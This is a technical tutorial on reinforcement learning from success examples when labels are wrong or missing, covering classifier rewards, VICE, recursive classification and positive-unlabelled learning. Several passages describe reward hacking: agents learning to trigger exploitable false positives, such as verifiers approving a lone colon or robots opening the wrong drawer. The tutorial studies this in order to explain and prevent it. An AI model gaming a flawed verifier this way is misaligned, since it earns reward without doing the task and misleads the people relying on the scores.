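# Learning a Goal from Success Examples When Some Labels Are Wrong or Missing

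## Goals given as examples of success, and how the labels go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program, the agent, receives a numerical reward after each action. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. Usually a person writes the rule that produces the reward, but they can instead give the agent examples of success, such as photographs of a tidy room, recordings of someone doing the job, or a list of past attempts marked pass or fail. The agent must then infer the goal from these examples. In real examples, people label some failures as successes and some successes as failures, and they leave many successes unlabelled.

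Examples of success are an alternative to rewards, which are hard to write because a designer has to put everything that matters about a task into a formula. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that an agent optimising such a formula can exploit it in ways nobody wanted. Providing examples is easier for the user. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, wanted to define robot tasks the way image recognition does, where a car detector and an aeroplane detector may use the same training formula and differ only in the pictures they train on. To specify "open the door", the user supplies observations with the door open. The user doesn't need to know how the robot should open it, or even be able to open it under the robot's limits. A person with two arms can arrange the scene for a robot with one, or find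 suitable pictures on the internet. With 200 examples of the finished state per task, their agent learned tasks that included picking up a hammer and knocking a nail into a board.

Giving examples is convenient, but it leaves the rule for success implicit, so a wrong example becomes part of the goal without anyone deciding that it should. A written reward, even a poor one, is a rule that people can read and dispute.

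### States, policies and the success event

A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the toys and the robot's arm. An *action* $a$ is something the agent can do in a state, and a *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Each action leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

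The *occupancy* of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that occupancy removes the recursion from calculations of expected reward. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's value is, up to a constant, the average reward over states weighted by occupancy, regardless of how the agent reached them.

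What remains is to say what success means. Eysenbach and colleagues use a variable $e$ that equals 1 when the task is solved at a given moment and 0 when it is not. The *success probability* $p(e=1 \mid s)$ is then the chance that state $s$ solves the task. It need not be 0 or 1. A photograph of a closed toy chest, say, is compatible with toys inside it and with toys somewhere else. The agent should maximise

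$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,p(e=1 \mid s),$$

which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the success probability as the reward. The trouble is that nobody gives the agent these probabilities. It has a pile of *success examples*, states that someone has presented as ones in which the task is solved.

### Success states, demonstrations and marked outcomes

The simplest kind of data is the success state alone, a snapshot of the finished task with no record of how it was reached. A person can often collect one by putting an object where it belongs and taking a picture, which is easier than steering a robot arm through the whole movement. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) describes robots that learned fabric placement and mug pushing with rewards inferred from such snapshots.

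A *demonstration* records a whole attempt, from the starting state to the end. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use the word only for recordings that include the expert's actions, and call a recording of states alone an *observation*. An agent that learns from observations has to infer which actions produced them. Demonstrations contain more information than success states but cannot replace them, because most of a demonstration shows the task still unsolved. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave whole expert trajectories to their recursive classification method, which they had designed for success states, it failed.

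Outcomes marked pass or fail include failures as well as successes. They are standard for training language models on mathematics and programming, in a procedure called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several responses to a problem, and a *verifier* gives each one a 1 or a 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of such verifiers and sort the verifiers by how they check a response. Some compare the final answer with an answer key, some run a program against tests, and some are language models acting as judges. People collect photographs and demonstrations before training begins, whereas a verifier marks whatever the agent produces as it learns. The agent's behaviour therefore affects which mistakes the verifier makes.

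### What three fields do with such data

Imitation learning tries to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Gammelli and colleagues describe the standard weakness of this method, which is that small errors take the agent into states the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy and its errors grow. If the demonstrations are bad, a cloned policy also copies the expert's mistakes along with the skill. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that some newer methods adjust the expert's influence according to how reliable the data seem to be.

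Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tries to recover a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for it. Gammelli and colleagues contrast this with cloning the expert's behaviour, using the example of an expert who shows a robot several fast routes across a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at a junction the expert never reached. A robot that infers a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a new route. But behaviour alone never determines the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration, and each method needs some further principle for choosing among the rewards that fit. The assumption that the expert acts optimally is another weakness, since people often don't.

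Research on noisy-label classification studies programs that learn to sort inputs into classes from partly wrong labels. It doesn't deal with actions, but it has the most developed vocabulary for labelling errors. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, distinguish three noise models. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same probability of being wrong, and the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. Under class-conditional noise, the probabilities depend on the true class, so a dog may be mislabelled as a cat more often than as a lorry. Under instance-dependent noise, they also depend on the individual input, and hard cases are mislabelled more often. For example, a dog in a low-contrast photograph can look like a cat in silhouette, and speckles can make a handwritten 5 look like an 8. Islam and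 colleagues degraded inputs in this way and had a pool of classifiers label them. They found that the amount of noise does not by itself determine how hard it is to learn from the labels, since two popular noise-tolerant methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, could fail in ways they did not when a similar amount of noise came from unreliable raters.

### Four faults in the labels

A *false positive* is a failure labelled as a success. Whether a label is a false positive depends on what the person wanted. In Gupta and Joshi's example, a correct final answer that rests on invalid steps is a success if the person wanted only the right answer, but a false positive if they wanted sound reasoning. When an agent learns only from success states, false positives are the main way a label can be plainly wrong, because every label is "success".

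A *false negative* is a success labelled as a failure, so training does not reinforce something the agent did right. Pass-or-fail data can contain many false negatives because a verifier rejects any success it fails to recognise.

A *missing label* is a success that carries no label and sits among the unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for this situation, which is common outside robotics. Medical records list only the diseases a doctor has found, and many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. Someone who never clicked on an advertisement may still have found it interesting. An unlabelled case is either a true negative or a positive that nobody labelled, and the data alone do not show which. The *class prior* is the share of true successes in the population the data come from, such as all the patients in a set of medical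 records, diagnosed or not. If the labelled examples come from a separate collection and the unlabelled data are a random sample of the population, the class prior is also the share of true successes in the unlabelled data. The *labelling propensity* is the probability that a true success with given features gets a label. Treating everything unlabelled as a failure turns each missing label into a false negative. The simple success classifiers that Robohub describes do this, because they take the user's examples as positives and every state the agent visits as a negative, including any in which it has succeeded.

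The fourth fault is uneven gathering, which can do damage even when every label is correct. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that the labelled positives may be those that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. In terms of the previous fault, the labelling propensity varies from case to case. For example, a patient with severe symptoms is more likely to see a doctor, and so to have the disease on record.

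For an agent learning a task, uneven gathering hides the very quantity it needs. Write $p_U(s)$ for how often the user visited state $s$, and $p_U(s \mid e=1)$ for how often $s$ turns up among the user's successes. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(e=1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)\;p_U(e=1)}{p_U(s)}.$$

The examples provide information about only the first factor in the numerator. Suppose a user has solved a task fifty times by each of two methods. Both methods may work every time, or one may work every time and the other only one time in ten, so that its fifty successes took 500 attempts. The hundred examples look the same either way. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that any method that learns from success examples has to assume something about $p_U(s)$, and observe that earlier work had made such an assumption without stating it. They give the example of a cleaning task in which a person mostly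 puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot's own experience mostly involves shelves near the floor. If the robot's learning method assumes that the person visited each state as often as the robot does, it will rate high shelves as more satisfactory than low ones, though they may be much harder for the robot to reach.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

False positives and false negatives also differ in their causes. A *random error* is a label error whose probability depends only on whether the outcome is truly a success. For example, someone sorting hundreds of photographs occasionally presses the wrong key, whatever the picture shows. False positives and false negatives may occur at different rates and still be random. A tired sorter could accept one bad picture in ten and reject one good picture in fifty.

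A *systematic error* depends on features of the outcome. For example, an answer checker that compares text character by character always marks "1/2" wrong when the key has "0.5". Statisticians make nearly the same distinction between systematic and other errors, but use different names. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) calls noise "completely at random" when it depends on nothing, "at random" when it depends on the true label, and "not at random", the only systematic kind, when it also depends on the features.

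The distinction between random and systematic errors matters more for an agent than for a classifier, because an agent chooses its outcomes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that under random errors the false-positive and false-negative rates stay constant throughout training. Under systematic errors, the rates can change as the agent learns. It can write "0.5" instead of "1/2" to avoid a false negative, or drift towards answers the verifier wrongly accepts. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate at the end.

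An *exploitable error* is a systematic false positive that the agent can learn to produce. For example, parents who inspect a bedroom from the doorway will pass a room with everything shoved under the bed, and a child soon learns this. Gupta and Joshi cite a case from language models in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. They add that an error is exploitable only if the agent produces the triggering output often enough for training to reinforce it. A wrong entry in an answer key is a systematic error, but an agent that never gives that wrong answer gains nothing from it. Learning to collect reward through an exploitable error is a form of reward hacking.

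### The tidying robot

Suppose a robot's owner wants it to tidy a playroom and gives it 100 photographs of rooms labelled "tidy". In 45 the toys are on a low shelf, and in another 45 they are on a high shelf. The other ten show a clear floor with the toys pushed under the sofa. The owner does not consider such a room tidy and included those ten by mistake.

The three outcomes differ in how hard they are for the robot. A policy for putting toys on the low shelf spends 0.8 of its discounted time in rooms where the toys are on that shelf, and the rest in rooms that are still a mess. The high shelf is harder to reach, so a policy for putting toys there spends only 0.4 of its discounted time in rooms where they are on it. Pushing toys under the sofa takes almost no time, so the fraction for that outcome is 1.0.

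| Where the toys are | Photographs | Truly tidy? | Time a devoted policy spends in this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low shelf | 45 | yes | 0.8 |
| High shelf | 45 | yes | 0.4 |
| Under the sofa | 10 | no | 1.0 |

The ten sofa photographs are false positives. They are systematic because the mistake is tied to a feature of the room (toys out of sight), and exploitable because the robot can produce that feature more easily than either of the real successes. The examples may also have been collected unevenly, and the photographs don't show how often the owner used each shelf or how many attempts went unphotographed. If the robot's own recordings contain tidy rooms, those are successes with missing labels.

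The robot can divide its effort among the outcomes. At the start of each session it can pick the low shelf, the high shelf or the sofa with probabilities $w_L$, $w_H$ and $w_S$ that add up to one, and pursue its choice until the session ends. Its occupancy is then the weighted average of the occupancies of the three policies that each pursue a single outcome, which gives $0.8\,w_L$ for the low shelf, $0.4\,w_H$ for the high shelf and $1.0\,w_S$ for the sofa. More generally, *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) explains that the occupancies an agent can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Any weighted average of two achievable occupancies is therefore also achievable.

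## How an agent learns a policy from success examples

The most direct way to use success examples is to turn them into a reward. A program learns to tell the examples from other states, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses its output as the reward. Most methods before 2021 worked in these two stages, and some robotics projects in 2026 still do. Recursive classification of examples, which Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov published in 2021, drops the separate reward and learns directly which actions lead to success. Both approaches have to fill in how often the user visited each state, because the examples do not contain this information.

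### A classifier as the reward

The program in the two-stage method is a *classifier*, usually a neural network, that estimates a state's success probability $p(e=1 \mid s)$. It trains on the user's examples, labelled 1, and on other states, labelled 0. The agent's reward in a state is the logarithm of the classifier's output. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that this logarithm often rises smoothly as a robot approaches its goal, which guides the robot before its first success.

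The weak point is the collection labelled 0, because nobody can photograph every kind of untidy room. As the robot practises, it reaches states unlike any the classifier trained on, and there the classifier's output is unreliable. If the output happens to be high in one of these states, the robot learns to return to it.

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to separate success states from states that a random policy had visited, then left it unchanged while the agent learned. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. Under one version of the objective it finished 2.7 metres from the goal, only slightly closer than it started. Under another it finished 3.9 metres from the goal, further away than it started.

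Their remedy, VICE, retrains the classifier after each round of practice, adding the states the agent has just visited to the training data with the label 0. If the classifier wrongly gives a state a high score, the agent visits it often, so the state soon appears many times among the negatives and its score falls. *SERL* (2024), which describes a software package for robot learning, compares this to a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces imitations and the other learns to tell them from real data. With VICE, the four-legged robot finished about 0.6 metres from the goal. It got closer than it did with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere, because the learned score also rewarded partial progress.

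VICE also creates false negatives by labelling the agent's own successes as failures. If the training data contains as many rooms tidied by the robot as owner's photographs of similar rooms, an optimal classifier outputs 0.5 for such a room. Positive-unlabelled reward learning avoids this by treating the agent's states as a mixture of successes and failures.

Singh and colleagues asked the user instead. They gave a real robot arm 80 success images per task. At fixed intervals, the robot showed the user the state that the classifier had scored highest since the last question, and asked whether it was a success. They chose high-scoring states because they wanted to remove false positives, and only a state with a high score can be one. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, which is the usual practice, worked poorly for them. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

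| Task | Fixed classifier | Classifier with questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The user answered between 25 and 75 questions per task. The method depends on those answers being correct, because a mistaken "yes" adds a false positive at a state the agent is already heading for. In a separate study, *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) flipped rewards at random and found that false positives harmed learning much more than false negatives did.

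### When success and a mistake rise together

Other projects keep the classifier fixed and choose its negatives more carefully. For *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people steered a robot through each task and pressed a button when it had succeeded. For some tasks, they also recorded extra samples of false positives and false negatives. *PAKT* (2026) describes a dataset of about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives include near misses, such as a memory module pushed only partway into its slot or touching the wrong slot.

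A general-purpose reward model scores a video of an attempt against a written instruction, which removes the need to train a classifier for each task. In *Robometer*, Liang and colleagues (2026) built one that estimates the probability of success, and counted an attempt as successful when the estimate passed 0.6. They found that another model, RoboReward, often gave its top score when a robot in a cluttered scene handled the wrong object.

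In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in Robometer. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer without completing the task in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's true completion signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate roughly unchanged. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer's score, but only to 10.0% after training on the true signal.

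Their explanation starts from a common form of training, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $r(\tau)$ the reward for a whole attempt $\tau$, the best policy makes each attempt occur with probability

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even if true successes score as high or higher. Most of the robot's early failures achieved little and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer scored much higher. Training replaced the low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer failures at the same time.

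The same low-scoring failures made Robometer look accurate. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. In a related experiment, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed the 0.6 threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. Someone who checked only the model's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed this problem.

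### Recursive classification of examples

Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the separate reward. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), learns the probability of *future* success after each action. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The future-success probability is

$$P^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(e=1 \mid s_{t+k}) \,\big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\big].$$

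$P^\pi$ is the success probability averaged over the occupancy that begins with a given state and action. An agent that knew $P^\pi$ could improve its policy by choosing the action with the highest $P^\pi$ in each state.

Learning $P^\pi$ would be an ordinary classification problem if someone had labelled every past action by whether success followed. In *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021), the agent has only the success examples and its own unlabelled experience, so the method infers the missing labels as it learns. A success example solves the task by definition, and any other state is promising if the next state is promising.

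**The classifier and its ratio.** The classifier $C(s,a)$ has to separate state-action pairs that lead to success from pairs drawn at random from the agent's data. Eysenbach and colleagues give the successful pairs a total weight of $p(e_+=1)$, the overall probability of future success, and the random pairs a weight of 1. The best possible classifier is then

$$C(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a \mid e_+=1)\,p(e_+=1)}{p(s,a \mid e_+=1)\,p(e_+=1) + p(s,a)}.$$

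Dividing by $1-C$ cancels the denominator, and Bayes' rule turns what is left into the quantity the agent needs:

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = \frac{p(s,a \mid e_+=1)\,p(e_+=1)}{p(s,a)} = P^\pi(s,a).$$

An output of 0.2, for example, stands for a future-success probability of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$.

**The loss.** Training this classifier in the usual way means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[P^\pi(s,a)\log C(s,a) + \log(1-C(s,a))\big],$$

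which contains the unknown $P^\pi$. But $P^\pi$ splits into success now and success later:

$$P^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[P^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. The success examples supply the part for success now. For success later, the method uses the classifier's own ratio at the next step,

$$w = \mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right].$$

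Putting both into the formula gives the objective that RCE maximises:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s^*}\big[\log C(s^*,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\big[\gamma w\log C(s,a) + \log(1-C(s,a))\big].$$

The term with $s^*$ pushes the output towards 1 at the success examples. The term $\log(1-C)$ pushes it towards 0 at every state in the agent's data, and the term with $w$ raises it again where the output at the next state is high. If the output at the next step is 0.2, then $w$ is 0.25, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the two terms for the agent's data balance when $C/(1-C)$ is 0.2475. This ratio therefore falls by 1% with each step back from success. Using a model's own prediction as a training target is called *bootstrapping*. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also uses it to pass rewards back to earlier actions.

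The agent repeatedly improves the classifier, shifts its policy towards actions with a high $C$, and collects new experience. Training treats wrong examples the same as right ones, so a photograph with toys under the sofa pushes the classifier's output towards 1 as strongly as any other. Bootstrapping then raises the output for every action that leads to that state.

**The Bellman equation and what it proves.** A Bellman equation expresses the value of an action through the reward now and the value of the next step. For the best possible classifier, the equation is

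$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right].$$

The term $(1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s)$ takes the place of the reward. The method never computes this term, because the success examples have the same effect on the loss. The full derivation also multiplies the term for the examples by a constant, the user's overall success rate $p_U(e=1)$, which the published loss omits. Without this factor, the ratio is the probability of future success multiplied by an unknown constant, so it still ranks actions in the same order but is no longer itself a probability.

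Eysenbach and colleagues prove that when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action in a table, the expected updates are equivalent to value iteration, which is known to converge. They also prove that a policy that always takes the action with the highest $C$ is at least as good at solving the task as the policy it replaces. Neither proof covers the neural networks they used in their experiments. They report that the trained classifier's predictions were poorly calibrated even when the policy worked well.

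### What stands in for the user's visits

The proofs also rest on an assumption about $p_U(s)$, how often the user visited each state. The derivation of the loss uses Bayes' rule to replace the unknown $p(e=1 \mid s)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\big[p(e=1 \mid s)\log C\big] = p_U(e=1)\sum_s p(s)\,\frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\,\log C.$$

Here $p(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs in the agent's data. RCE assumes that $p(s)$ equals $p_U(s)$, so the two cancel, leaving an average that the agent can compute from the success examples. If they differed, the agent could not correct for the difference because it does not know $p_U(s)$. In effect, the reward for a state is its share of the success examples divided by its share of the agent's data.

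The same 100 photographs can therefore define different goals for the tidying robot. Suppose the robot learns from one of two fixed recordings of its own behaviour. For each outcome, the table shows its share of the photographs divided by its share of the recording, then multiplied by the time a policy devoted to that outcome spends in it (0.8, 0.4 and 1.0, as before).

| Where the toys are | Share of photographs | Share of recording A | Value from A | Share of recording B | Value from B |
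|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shelf | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| High shelf | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Under the sofa | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

The low shelf is the right choice because it is easier to reach and the room is equally tidy with toys on either shelf. With recording A, the robot prefers the high shelf only because it has rarely put toys there. With recording B, it prefers to put toys under the sofa because the recording contains few rooms with toys there, so each of the ten wrong photographs counts for more.

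Eysenbach and colleagues found that RCE often worked even when the assumption was false. They also derived a worst-case version that assumes nothing about the user's visits. In their experiments, they kept collecting new data, so a state lost value as the agent visited it more. Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Example-Based Control*, later turned the same assumption into a definition. They define the reward as $r(s) = c\,p_*(s)/p_\tau(s)$, where $p_*$ is the frequency among the examples, $p_\tau$ is the frequency in the recorded data and $c$ is a constant. Under this definition, any collection of examples a user assembles defines a reward, and including the same photograph twice doubles the reward for that state.

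In an appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues work out what two earlier methods had silently assumed. The ideal VICE classifier measures

$$\frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)}{q(s)} = \frac{p(e=1 \mid s)}{p_U(e=1)}\cdot\frac{p_U(s)}{q(s)},$$

where $q(s)$ is how often a state occurs among the negatives. This is proportional to the success probability only if the user visited states as often as they occur among the negatives. In VICE, the negatives come from the agent's own behaviour, so $q$ changes throughout training. The appendix also covers a method by Nasiriany from 2020, which estimates how common each state is among the examples and uses that estimate as the reward. This leaves $p_U(s)$ in the reward as a multiplier, so the agent prefers states that the user visited often, whether or not those states were reliable successes.

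### The experiments of 2021

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks. In five, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, close a box or move an object into a bin. In the other two, a robotic hand had to open a door or hammer in a nail. Each task came with 200 success states and no reward. They compared RCE with methods including VICE, three other methods that learn a reward (DAC, ORIL and PURL) and SQIL, which gives every example a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0.

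RCE did best on all seven tasks, and it was the only method to make any progress on several of them, including moving the object into the bin and hammering the nail. SQIL, the next best method, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. The researchers had checked that every comparison method could learn a simple reaching task, so outright programming errors probably don't explain the poor results. With camera images as input, RCE also learned to reach for objects whose sizes differed from those in the examples, and it was the only method that learned to clear an object off a table. All the methods, including RCE, failed on image versions of the seven main tasks.

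For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the examples by placing objects in solved positions in the simulator. The results therefore show how well RCE learns from correct examples, but give little evidence about how it handles wrong ones. RCE did about as well with 20 examples on the pushing task, and with one example on the drawer task, as it did with more.

One other test involved wrong examples, although that was not its purpose. RCE failed when it was given whole expert demonstrations as success examples, most of which were false positives. SQIL also did worse with states from demonstrations than with success states, even though it was designed for demonstrations.

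### Later methods

Two later methods learn *offline*, from fixed recordings and without any practice. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, began with the same Bayes' rule and looked for an objective without the user's visits. They showed that, for an agent with occupancy $d$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[p_U(e=1 \mid s)\big] \ \geq\ -D\big(d \,\|\, p_U(s \mid e=1)\big) + D\big(d \,\|\, p_U(s)\big) + \text{const},$$

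where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative. The user's visits appear only in the second divergence, and dropping it leaves a smaller but still valid lower bound. Maximising that bound means making the agent's occupancy resemble the distribution of the examples. Ma and colleagues compare this to imitating an expert who can teleport straight to a solved state.

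The agent then tries to reproduce the proportions in its examples, including the wrong examples. If the tidying robot could match its photographs exactly, it would spend a tenth of its time in rooms with toys under the sofa. The method did better than an offline version of RCE on all four simulated tasks tested, and it was the only method to solve a task involving a microwave in a simulated kitchen.

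Hatch and colleagues trained a model on the recordings to predict which states are likely to follow each action, then scored an action by averaging these predictions over the success examples. Because the model learns from the large set of recordings, the method needs few success examples. In a block-pushing task with camera images, one example worked as well as 200, while ORIL, which learns a reward from the examples, did worse with fewer of them. If the only example were mislabeled, though, the agent would learn the wrong goal.

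Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) worked on exploration in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*. A picture of a finished task gives an agent no hint about the long sequence of actions that leads to it, so they added examples of simpler tasks, such as reaching for, grasping, lifting and releasing an object. During practice, the agent switches between policies for these tasks and a policy for the main one, and each policy also learns from the data collected by all the others.

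This varied experience led the agent to estimate higher values for some unfamiliar states than for the success examples, and it headed for those states instead of the goal. In one case it grasped two blocks at once, and in another it nearly inserted the wrong block into a slot. These errors came from the value estimates, not from wrong labels. Ablett and colleagues added a penalty whenever an estimate exceeded the average value of the success examples, which removed the problem. A real robot arm then learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200 minutes, while SQIL, without the extra tasks or the penalty, learned neither task.

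They also found that SQIL almost always outperformed RCE, the reverse of the 2021 result. The original RCE code did no better than their own version, so a faulty copy does not seem to be the reason. The difference may be partly because Eysenbach and colleagues trained RCE with predictions from ten steps ahead as well as from the next step, but did not do the same for SQIL. Adding the ten-step predictions substantially improved RCE's results on two of the three tasks where they measured the effect.

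SQIL is simpler than RCE, but a state's average reward still depends on how often the agent visits it. When a state occurs both in the examples and in the agent's data, its average reward is the fraction of its occurrences that come from the examples. That fraction falls as the agent visits the state more often, because every success the agent achieves itself enters the data with a reward of 0.

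## Missing labels and weighting by inverse frequency

SQIL's rewards fall because it treats every unlabelled state as a failure, which is a common shortcut. A classifier trained this way learns how likely a state is to be labelled, not how likely it is to be a success. If people label one in five successes, regardless of kind, a state that is certain to be a success gets an output of only 0.2. The outputs are too low, but they still rank the states correctly. If people label some kinds of success more often than others, the ranking can be wrong too. For example, a state that always solves the task but is labelled one time in ten scores 0.1, below the 0.5 for a state that solves it half the time and is always labelled when it does.

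Labelling everything an agent does as a failure does more harm as the agent improves. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, studied this in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards an agent for reaching states that a classifier classifies as an expert's. At the start, nearly everything the agent does is a failure, so labelling it 0 does little harm. Once the agent succeeds, its states look like the expert's, and the classifier can separate the two only by features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting. Xu and Denil saw this while a simulated arm learned to lift an object. The classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but gradually stopped accepting held-out expert demonstrations, because it had memorised its training examples.

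### The loss on failures, without any labelled failures

*Positive-unlabelled learning* treats the unlabelled data as a mixture of successes and failures. Let $L_1(x)$ be the classifier's loss on a state $x$ if that state is a success, and $L_0(x)$ its loss if the state is a failure. Write $P$ for the successes, $N$ for the failures, $U$ for the unlabelled data and $\alpha$ for the class prior. With complete labels, the average loss, or *risk*, would be

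$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_1] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_N[L_0].$$

Nobody has labelled any failures, so the second term looks impossible to compute. But if the unlabelled data are a random sample of the population, a share $\alpha$ of them are successes and the rest are failures, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_U[L_0] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_0] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_N[L_0].$$

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the risk gives

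$$R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_1] + \mathbb{E}_U[L_0] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_0].$$

The formula first computes the loss on every unlabelled state as if it were a failure, then subtracts the part that comes from successes. Suppose a fifth of a robot's recorded states are successes, and $L_0$ averages 0.5 over the recording and 1.2 over the labelled successes. The failures then contribute $0.5 - 0.2 \times 1.2 = 0.26$ to the risk, or 0.325 per failure. The calculation requires the class prior. It also requires the labelled successes to be a random sample of all successes, a condition statisticians call "selected completely at random".

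The true loss on failures is never negative, but this estimate of it can be. A neural network can memorise the labelled successes and give them outputs extremely close to 1. Under the usual logarithmic loss, $L_0$ then grows without limit on those examples, and the refund drives the estimated risk far below zero although the network has learned nothing general. Xu and Denil adopted a correction that Kiryo and colleagues had published in 2017, which sets a floor under the estimate:

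$$\tilde R = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_1] + \max\big(-\beta,\ \mathbb{E}_U[L_0] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_0]\big).$$

The small constant $\beta \geq 0$ allows for noise from training on small batches. When the estimate falls below $-\beta$, the algorithm reverses the direction of the update so that the estimate rises again.

### What a wrong class prior does

The effect of a wrong class prior follows from the formula. At a single state $x$, the risk multiplies $L_1$ by $\alpha\,p_P(x)$ and $L_0$ by $p_U(x) - \alpha\,p_P(x)$, where $p_P$ and $p_U$ are the state's frequencies among the successes and in the unlabelled data. With logarithmic loss, the best possible output is

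$$C(x) = \alpha\,\frac{p_P(x)}{p_U(x)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With the right $\alpha$, this is the success probability. If someone assumes $\alpha'$ instead, every output changes by the factor $\alpha'/\alpha$. Assuming half the true value gives a certain success an output of only 0.5, and assuming double the true value gives a state with an even chance of success an output of 1.

Xu and Denil found both errors in the lifting task. With a low class prior, the classifier labelled all trajectories as failures, and with a high one it labelled them all as successes. At 0.5 it sorted held-out demonstrations and held-out failures correctly, and the policy trained on its output was the best. They found this value by trying several, which requires a way to compare the resulting policies. The right value also rises during training, because successes make up more and more of the agent's data, but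 Xu and Denil kept theirs fixed. The ideal classifier's average output on the unlabelled data cannot exceed the assumed class prior, so a classifier trained with 0.5 has to undervalue some successes once they make up more than half of that data.

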